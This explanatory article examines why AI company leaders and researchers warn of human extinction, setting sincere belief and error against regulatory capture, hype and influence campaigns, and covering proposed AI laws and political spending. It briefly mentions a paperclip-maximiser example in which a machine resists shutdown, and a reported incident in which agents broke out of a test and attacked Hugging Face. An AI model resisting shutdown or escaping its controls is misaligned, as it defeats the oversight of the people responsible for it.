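# Why AI insiders warn of human extinction: regulatory capture, hype, influence campaigns and sincere error

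## What do the warnings say, and how are they explained?

Since 2023, many people who build artificial intelligence have warned publicly that it poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Some run frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general AI models. Others have resigned from those companies or are academics. Manufacturers rarely call their own product deadly, and critics have proposed several explanations for the warnings, from a bid for favourable regulation to plain error.

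### From Bostrom's book to the wave of 2026

The idea predates the AI companies. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This process, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same, is now called recursive self-improvement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out the danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, his word for a system that far exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) retells his best-known example. Someone gives a superintelligent machine the goal of making paper clips. The machine takes resources from every other use and fights anyone who tries to shut it down, because a shutdown would end production. A badly specified goal is enough to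 cause this, even if the machine has no malice or consciousness. Researchers call the difficulty of getting such goals right the alignment problem, and they have not solved it.

For years the claim circulated mainly among AI researchers and on the forums of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort and whose donors fund much of the work on AI risk. It reached a wider audience in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

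On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It warned of machines flooding the public with propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace people, and the loss of control of civilisation. By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures.

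Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's systems, announced on 1 May that he had left Google. CNN reported that he left so he could speak freely about the risks, and that he did not want to criticise Google. At that point he emphasised misuse, and according to Fortune (2023), he found it hard to see how anyone could keep "bad actors" from using AI for bad things.

The shortest of the warnings came on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made public a single sentence of 22 words. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside such risks as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head their companies, all signed, as did Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer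 scientists. No leader of Meta signed. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories when the statement was released.

The warnings of 2026 repeat much of this to a far larger audience. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing, a coordinated slowing of frontier development, and Amodei took up the same proposal in an essay in September. Between the two, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post on X that drew over 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that Jan Leike wrote a nearly identical post when he left OpenAI in May 2024, and it drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million.

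Lichtenberg attributes part of the difference to timing, since by September most Americans opposed new data centres near them. He also borrows Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's concept of an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible merely because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so Coxon's hundred million views are not evidence of whether he was right.

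### Possible, likely, imminent

The extinction statement contains no probability or date, so people could sign it whether they thought extinction was likely within ten years or barely possible within a hundred.

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, signed the statement and regretted it within days. The press coverage surprised him, particularly the New York Times headline, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). On 1 June 2023 he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons as dangers to take seriously without panic, and he thought spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He admitted, "Clearly I should have focused on the word 'extinction,' and not the relative comparisons."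 He also endorsed a reply to the statement, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, in which Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off and would require a scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee.

The pause letter had drawn signatures like Schneier's. For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), wrote to 143 of the letter's early signatories, heard back from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not envision the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but signed anyway. Most wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public, and their worries ranged from misinformation to the concentration of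 power. The paper is coursework that was not peer reviewed, and its respondents were self-selected, so the proportions may be off. It still shows that a signature on a famous warning is weak evidence of what the signatory expects to happen.

The claims of 2026 are more specific. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the board of its nonprofit foundation that week, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as saying that if people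 build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects a permanent loss of control, and then "most people could die". A reader can accept that conditional claim and still doubt that anyone is about to build superintelligence.

The probabilities people quote also refer to different events. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that people in the field use "p(doom)" for their personal probability of disaster, but some mean literal extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Hinton's 10% to 20% refers to extinction. Amodei's 25% refers to things going "really, really badly", which could also describe many disasters that leave survivors. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives 99.99%. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, calls any figure a wild guess and thinks doom is much less likely than nuclear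 holocaust. Axios adds that inside an AI lab, "10%" can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented. Outsiders hear it as a measured risk, like the failure rate of an aircraft.

A critic who shows that superintelligence is decades away would therefore answer Hubinger and Christiano but would not refute the 2023 statement. The Brookings commentary of July 2025 took this position, accepting that the danger was real in principle but arguing that it was remote. Its argument relied partly on the failings of the AI agents of that time, and agents have since become far more autonomous and far more useful in AI research.

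### Six explanations

Someone may warn of extinction because they believe the danger is real, and they may be correct. Every other explanation is a reason to doubt that they are sincere, to doubt that they are correct, or to consider one of these irrelevant.

The mildest alternative explanation is a sincere false alarm, in which the danger is absent or much smaller than claimed. The computer scientist Newport argues for this explanation in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. In his view, nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, larger language models will not get there, and recursive self-improvement is an old trope that lets people skip the technical details. He still considers the belief in superintelligence genuine, and blames it for reckless experiments. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* offers a variant in which the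 industry promoted a myth of its own genius so successfully that its leaders now seem to believe it. Psychologists would call this motivated reasoning, in which a person's wishes influence what he sincerely believes.

Critics also accuse the companies of seeking regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. This charge has two versions that are hard to reconcile. In The Atlantic's *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy* (June 2023), critics called the rules the companies proposed toothless. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes the version most popular today, which involves strict rules: if AI is dangerous enough, governments may trust only a few large, well-connected firms with it and ban everyone else. Such rules would heavily burden open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because their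 makers cannot control what happens after the download.

A simpler commercial motive is advertising. Talk of extinction "makes the product seem more powerful", the linguist Emily Bender told The Atlantic. On this view, customers will assume that a system able to end humanity can also do routine office work. This suspicion grew in September 2026 because Anthropic was weeks from a stock-market flotation that could value it at $2 trillion.

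Other critics see the warnings as a distraction. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called the apocalypse a "ghost story" that hijacks attention from the problems regulators need to solve. On this account, the companies gain by discussing a future catastrophe, for which nobody can yet sue them, instead of harms they might be sued over, such as discrimination, surveillance or the treatment of workers.

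The last explanation is that the warnings are part of an organised campaign. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, claimed that the foundation Open Philanthropy had bought a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. Fortune (2025) traced what he called "propaganda money" largely to effective altruists. Others have made similar claims about Coxon's post, calling it a "psyop" (a military term for a planned operation to influence an audience) or astroturfing (hiding a message's sponsor so that it looks like spontaneous public opinion). Sacks attributes the alarm to donors who want AI slowed down, whereas critics who allege advertising or regulatory capture attribute it to the companies themselves.

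### Belief, benefit and truth

These explanations conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions: what the warner believes, who benefits from the warning, and whether the claim is true.

| Explanation | Does the warner believe it? | Who benefits? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere and right | Yes | Left open | Yes |
| Sincere and mistaken | Yes | Left open | No, or much exaggerated |
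| Seeking favourable rules | Left open | Large AI companies | Left open |
| Selling the product | Left open | AI companies and their investors | Left open |
| Distracting from present harms | Left open | Companies answerable for those harms | Left open |
| Organised campaign | Left open: a sponsor can pay for a message he believes | The sponsors | Left open |

Suppose a roofer tells a homeowner that her roof will not last the winter. He earns money if she hires him, whether or not he believes the warning and whether or not it is true. He may believe it and be wrong, or he may be lying about a roof that really is about to fall in. A retired roofer next door who gives the same warning earns nothing from it, and he too can be right or wrong.

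The signatories of May 2023 differed in this way. Altman ran a company with a large stake in any future regulation. Hinton had quit his job at Google. Schneier had no AI company and did not believe in the extinction risk. They all signed the same sentence, and whether it is true does not depend on who signed it, so explaining one signatory's motive could not settle the question.

Commentators often slide from one question to the next. Newport's *Dear AI Companies* argued in June 2026 that either the companies believe their warnings and should stop work at once, or they do not and are frightening millions of people for money. This argument is about the companies' beliefs and conduct, and does not depend on whether superintelligence is possible. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* allows that Coxon may be sincere but holds that the industry's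 doomsaying excites investors. The two claims are compatible because only the second is about the industry as a whole. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* asks whether the laboratories are building an extinction machine or committing fraud, and suggests they may be doing both.

Doubt that the warnings are true can turn into doubt that they are sincere, without any evidence about what the people giving them believe. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) examines the quarrel between researchers who work on AI's present harms and those who work on its future dangers. It traces much of the mistrust to a disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is. People who think the chance is negligible find it harder to believe that others are sincerely alarmed. The paper treats whether companies benefit from attention to existential risk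 as a separate question, on which people can disagree whatever their other views.

Alexander calls all the cynical explanations "clearly false", but his evidence mainly concerns whether company leaders believe the warnings and whether their companies benefit from them. He argues that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the warnings would make a stupid commercial plot. Only his appeal to experts outside the companies, including a survey of AI researchers, bears much on whether the warnings are true, and experts can all make the same mistake. By September, Newport had come to think that the companies' commitment to futurist ideas drives much of their behaviour, with their coming flotations as a possible extra motive. He and Alexander therefore largely agree that the companies' leaders mean what they say, but disagree about whether there is anything to fear.

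## Would the companies that warn gain from the rules they ask for?

The charge of regulatory capture requires that the proposed rules would hurt the large companies' competitors more than the companies themselves, and that the companies have actually pushed for such rules. It could be true even if no one is lying, since a company can profit from a law that its leaders sincerely think necessary.

### How a firm can gain from a rule that binds it

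The economist George Stigler set out the theory in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He argued that industries usually want regulation and obtain it for their own benefit, whereas many economists had assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. A government can do things for an industry that it cannot do for itself, such as keeping out new competitors or holding back substitutes. One of Stigler's examples was the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the 1930s, which suited the railways. The benefits of such a rule go to a few firms, which each gain enough to pay for lobbyists, while the costs are spread across so many customers that each loses too little to notice.

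Companies can capture regulators without bribing them, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. Regulators who do not understand a technology ask the people who do, and in AI many of those people work for the companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes AI as especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, the firms know more than the officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. It also cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broad definition of capture as any process by which special interests affect what the state does. That definition also covers a company persuading a government not to regulate.

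A firm may even welcome a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more, a strategy economists call "raising rivals' costs". Suppose a law makes every AI developer spend $10 million a year on tests, audits and lawyers. That is 0.025% of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $50 million, which could easily be more than the smaller company's profit. If the small company closes, the large one can pick up its customers, who may be worth far more than $10 million.

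If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the small company pays nothing, the large one still pays its $10 million, and the large company's advantage disappears. A growing company that crosses the threshold would face a new cost of 2% of its revenue, a much smaller barrier than 20%. Whether large companies gain from a rule therefore depends heavily on where the law sets the threshold.

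Real costs could be much higher than in this example. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture as an outside evaluator for $1 billion over five years. At $200 million a year, that would be 0.5% of the large company's revenue and four times the small one's. One rich company chose to spend this much, and a legal minimum could be far lower. But if regulators came to treat this amount as the standard, exemptions would matter even more.

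The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how self-serving rules win public support. Baptists in the American South campaigned against Sunday sales of alcohol, arguing that drinking was wrong. Bootleggers gave the same laws quiet political support because their legal competitors had to close for a day. Yandle called this coalition "bootleggers and Baptists". The Baptists are sincere, and they may also be right about alcohol. AI is unusual because one person can fill both roles. Amodei, for example, argues from principle and also runs a company that might profit from the rules.

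### The charge since 2023

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's scheme to AI and cast the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers. That October the computer scientist Andrew Ng said that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of attempting regulatory capture.

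David Sacks later directed the charge at Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's admiring *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) begins with a May 2025 podcast in which Sacks said that loss of control and widespread job loss were "legitimate things to worry about", but that people were exaggerating them without evidence and that he suspected an agenda. In October 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature". The next day Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was harming start-ups, according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*.

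Clark answered that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said that he would have preferred a single federal standard, but that Anthropic had backed a state law because Congress had failed to act.

By August 2026 Amodei and Hassabis were supporting a federal body to test models before release. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for their licences. He predicted that models would wait in line for approval, that China would win the race, and that the result would be "pure regulatory capture". In September he said "The ultimate target is open source", in remarks that the conservative newsletter Amuse on X quotes and defends.

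The Chinese state newspaper Global Times has also made this charge. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes its description of Amodei's proposals as an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Sacks expects the same proposals to give China the lead. They can't both be right about the effect on China, but both could be right that large American companies would benefit.

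### What the companies have asked for

In May 2023 Altman proposed to a Senate committee that a new agency license the most capable AI models. Licensing is the form of regulation that most worries people who study capture, because the licensed firms often help decide who else may enter. Amodei testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee the same year and, according to The American Conservative, asked for controls on the development of AI models, a "testing and auditing regime", and money for research on measuring what models can do.

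Amodei made more detailed requests in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wanted the government to require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the proposals would provoke new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules "to lock in its own dominance".

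"We Must Pace the Frontier" followed on 12 September. Amodei argued that AI was progressing faster because it was helping to build its successors, and he pointed to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the software platform Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his hope that an extra year or two of alignment work could "greatly reduce the risk". He did not ask companies to stop training models.

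The essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier AI company would admit outside evaluators and give them roughly the access of an employee to check whether the company follows its own safety practices. Amodei compared them to the federal supervisors who work inside large American banks, and Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China. In a passage that The American Conservative quotes, Amodei called regulation of every American frontier company the best way to slow the pace, because it also covers companies that refuse to cooperate. Until then, he wanted the companies to coordinate voluntarily.

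Competition law is an obstacle to the second step. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to restrain trade unreasonably. Courts judge most joint projects by weighing the benefits against the harms, but they condemn a bare agreement to restrict output without that weighing, because cartels restrict output to raise prices. A court could treat a promise among AI companies to slow down together as such an agreement, and a safety argument probably would not save it, according to the briefing. Companies that shared safety research while each chose its own timetable would be in a better legal position.

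Amodei acknowledged the problem. He wrote that some kinds of coordination would "require government support", and a footnote mentioned government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) notes that Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the plan within hours. So the heads of four competing companies favoured the kind of limits that the law normally treats as a conspiracy against customers. A cartel would want the same permission to coordinate, but it would be less likely to want evaluators in its offices or a government mediator in its meetings.

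OpenAI also called for mandatory national rules in September. It has long held that only the federal government should regulate AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), whereas Anthropic has supported stricter state laws. A single national law could be tougher than the state laws it replaces or much weaker, so the request alone is weak evidence of what OpenAI wants.

Amodei published a second part of his essay on 30 November. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists the five principles that he wants Congress to adopt:

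- Companies would have to assess risks when they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
- All frontier companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model could not help to build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work.
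- An agency could stop the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

### Start-ups and open models

Amodei wants these rules to apply only to frontier companies. Lawfare notes that he repeatedly stresses the need to spare smaller companies, and most laws and drafts contain some such exemption. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, imposes its heaviest duties only on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a federal draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that also uses a $500 million threshold.

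A company with $50 million in revenue pays nothing under such laws. Thresholds this high are hard to reconcile with The American Conservative's prediction that onerous regulations will "strangle new companies in the cradle".

Anthropic's own proposal, however, would cover developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The research budget test would cover a well-funded newcomer that has not yet sold anything, which is the kind of newcomer most likely to overtake Anthropic. That kind is also the most likely to build a dangerous model, so a legislator who cared only about safety would want to cover it too. In any case, a company that spends $1 billion on research could pay $10 million for compliance with 1% of that budget.

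The objection about open-weight models is stronger because it does not depend on the cost of compliance. Nobody can monitor or recall such a model after its release, so Amuse on X concludes that any rule requiring these abilities for approval automatically excludes open models, even if the word "ban" never appears. The newsletter adds that Anthropic has acknowledged these facts about open weights, and that Amodei says he opposes a blanket ban. It argues that his intentions don't matter, because the effect would be to leave a handful of licensed firms at the frontier.

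Open models are serious competitors for companies that sell access to closed ones. A customer who can download a nearly equivalent model can run it on his own machines instead of paying Anthropic or OpenAI. The revenue threshold would exempt small open-weight developers, but many of them build on models released by much larger firms, which the rules would cover. Strict federal rules could therefore reduce the supply of open models even with a generous exemption for start-ups.

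But the same technical facts worry people who have nothing to sell. If an open model could help someone make a biological weapon, it matters a great deal that nobody can recall it. A regulator who didn't care about Anthropic's profits might still write the rule that Sacks fears. A rule that burdened open models too weak to be dangerous would count as evidence of capture. Amodei's principles cover only models at or near the frontier, so there is no such evidence so far.

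Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the power to switch it off. Le Pogam expects that rules for frontier companies alone would let those companies write the rules and then shut out competitors. His fear fits Stigler's theory of regulation. An exemption protects a small firm from the current rules, but the firms that regulators deal with every week will have the most influence on later ones.

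### What they spend money on

OpenAI has often lobbied against strict rules. Altman asked the Senate for licensing rules, but Time magazine reported that his company had urged European officials not to class general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk under the EU's AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety plans from the developers of the most expensive models, and argued that such rules were a federal matter. When California passed the milder SB 53 a year later, Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said after the bill passed that it could "live with it".

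Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that talk of extinction helped the industry escape regulation in Europe. In September 2023 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the language of that year's extinction statement and praised the voluntary rules AI companies had adopted in the United States. A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. The sequence fits his argument, but he gives no evidence that the warnings changed her mind, and the Commission had many other reasons to listen to industry.

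For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and three colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about which companies influence policy in the United States, how they do it, and what regulatory capture there would look like. Many of the experts worried more about weak rules than strict ones. They mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals at the expense of others. In 15 of the 17 interviews, they named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss. The study records the impressions of a small group and does not measure whether any company changed a law. Still, it fits the observation in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades.

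OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has also given money to opponents of regulation. Leading the Future, which favours light federal rules, is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that it had $125 million from donors who included Brockman, Andreessen and Andreessen's partner Benjamin Horowitz. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million.

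OpenAI says that Brockman's donations are personal and that it neither directs the group nor has any view of its operations, according to a statement quoted in Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the company. But the newsletter notes that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped set up the group, and quotes a policy strategist who says that congressional offices routinely treat the group's wishes as OpenAI's. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 October 2026 that Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million because the matter had become "so much of a distraction".

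Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants stricter rules and opposes federal attempts to override state AI laws. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that Anthropic had barred the group from using its first $20 million to influence federal elections, although reporters had widely assumed that the money would pay for campaign advertising. Exame's *Anthropic, do Claude, dobra aporte eleitoral para US$ 40 milhões* (2026) reports the same restriction on the company's money after the second gift in July. The group's allied super PACs needed other donors for their election spending, and Amodei himself was one of them.

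The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI safety law, who ran for Congress in Manhattan and lost. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent $15 million to support him and Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him. Over the whole campaign, Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, although many of them ran in safe seats.

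This spending shows that AI companies back different kinds of regulation, and that capture can mean opposite things for different companies. Leading the Future's spending fits the capture that Wei's experts feared, in which industry keeps rules weak. Anthropic's spending fits a sincere wish for safety and Sacks's accusation equally well, since a company that hoped to profit from strict rules would also fund people who want them. To tell these motives apart, one has to look at the rules Anthropic drafts when it is not writing for the public.

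### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft federal law, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft would require developers to test their most powerful models, disclose the results and submit to independent evaluators. The companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome.

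The bill would let the government block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Even then, the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic had written in June that states should keep their full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law.

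The angriest critics were people who want more regulation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic's policy team had put its business interests ahead of safety, and that the company seemed more worried about enforcement against itself than about whether the government could enforce rules on everyone. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered. But he found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill by Obernolte and Trahan, in two important ways: it gave regulators almost no power to write new rules and less authority to shut down a model in an emergency.

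Bullock also suggested an innocent reason for the weakness, which is that Anthropic might distrust the president who would use those powers. The Trump administration had banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026 and had forced it in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A company treated this way could believe in catastrophic risk and still want a judge to check how the White House uses those powers.

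Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft as a starting point for discussion. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz's second post on the subject, quotes Cimino as saying that some ideas from the pacing essay were too new to put into legal language. Cimino also promised to revise the section on state laws. Six weeks later, Amodei asked for considerably more in his second essay than the draft had included.

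| | Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Amodei's second essay, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply? | Developers of the most powerful models with revenue above $500 million | Developers of very large models with AI revenue above $500 million or research spending above $1 billion | Frontier companies only |
| What can the government do? | Fine companies up to $1 million per violation per day | Ask a federal judge to block a model that poses an imminent and very large risk | Block a release, a training run or internal use |
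| What happens to state laws? | A three-year freeze on laws about how developers build models | Federal law overrides some rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Federal law sets a minimum, and states may go further |

The draft weakens Sacks's case, because a company that wanted to shut out its competitors would be unlikely to propose a regulator this weak. It is also awkward for Anthropic, which privately offered Congress less than it was asking for in public and left out parts that would have limited its own freedom. That looks more like an ordinary firm protecting itself from government than a would-be monopolist or a company that expects a catastrophe. The November essay may reflect a change of mind, or only the fact that an essay is easier to write than a law. The next version of the bill should help show which.

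The companies have also made promises that require little of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and four others signed the White House Accord in September 2026, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Such an agreement doesn't keep competitors out, but its signatories can argue that Congress no longer needs to act.

### Would a monopolist ask for limits on its own best models?

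Donald Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. He meant that the leaders could not be serious. Defenders of the companies can use the same question to make the main objection to the capture theory, which is that leaders who wanted profit would have chosen cheaper rules.

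Amodei's proposals partly support this reply. A waiting period before a new model may work on its successor would most hurt the company with the best new model. In the second essay he described a delay of six weeks as "very substantial", since the American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with every safety rule. Regulated industries often seek laws under which compliance protects them from lawsuits. Anthropic would have had an obvious reason to ask for that protection, but Amodei argued against it.

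Amodei also supported coordination before Anthropic existed. Alexander quotes a July 2017 interview in which Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, hoped that organisations working on advanced AI could be made to cooperate so that safety did not suffer. He could not have been protecting Anthropic, though OpenAI was already one of the leading laboratories.

The reply is that a leading company can profit from a rule that slows everyone down. Each company spends billions on its next model largely because it expects its competitors to do the same, so if they all slow down together, each saves money without losing its place. The companies in front benefit most, because the slowdown keeps others from overtaking them. In September 2026, Alberto thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were in front and that the others would find it hard to catch up.

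Whether a speed limit protects the leader depends on the law's wording. Suppose one company is 120 days ahead of another, and a law requires a 90-day wait before a new model can help build the next one. If every company has to wait after each of its own new models, the leader can start using its model on day 90 and the follower on day 210, so the gap is still 120 days. If only models that advance the frontier trigger the wait, the leader still has to wait until day 90, but the follower's model matches an existing one, so the follower can use it on day 120 and the gap shrinks to 30 days.

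Anthropic's 14-day trial of a waiting period is of the second kind, since it applies to models that raise the highest level of performance. A leading company that got this rule written into law would give up part of its lead. Amodei's proposal to Congress covers frontier models with a large increase in capability, but it leaves open whether the increase is over the company's own previous model or over every company's. He also suggests no values for the capability thresholds that would allow regulators to stop a training run, and would let an agency choose them. Nobody can calculate which company would gain until someone defines the increase and sets the thresholds.

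## Does talk of extinction sell AI or distract from present harms?

The companies could profit from the warnings even if no government acted on them. Fear may make AI look more valuable, and talk of a future catastrophe may draw attention away from the harm AI does now.

### From danger to demand

The sales argument is that talk of extinction raises an AI company's sales and valuation. People who believe a machine could kill everyone will assume it can also do valuable work, so they will want to buy the product or own part of the company.

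Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, connects this to the industry's finances in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He points out that AI is enormously expensive, its business model is still speculative, and the investments pay off only if people adopt AI throughout their working and private lives. He doubts that they will do so for a product that merely works. He calls the warnings part of the sale, "intentional or not", and accepts that the risks may be real, so his argument does not depend on anyone lying. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, similarly claims that stories of rogue AI agents impress investors.

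A commentary in the Indian business newspaper Mint adds that the companies have few examples of AI earning quick returns for the businesses that use it. With stock-market listings approaching, frightening stories can take the place of such examples, because people notice bad news more than good. The commentary also suggests that a company that is first to report the dangers of its own product looks unusually responsible, and can then claim to be the best protector against them. But the commentary is wrong about one detail. It says the people spreading the alarm never blame a particular company, which protects every listing, but Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which Marx quotes, accused OpenAI and Anthropic by name of "gambling with our lives".

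Critics often call such warnings "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, who studies science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word in a 2021 post that Vice identifies as *You're Doing it Wrong*. He defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Such criticism accepts a company's inflated claims about its technology but presents them as a threat instead of a promise.

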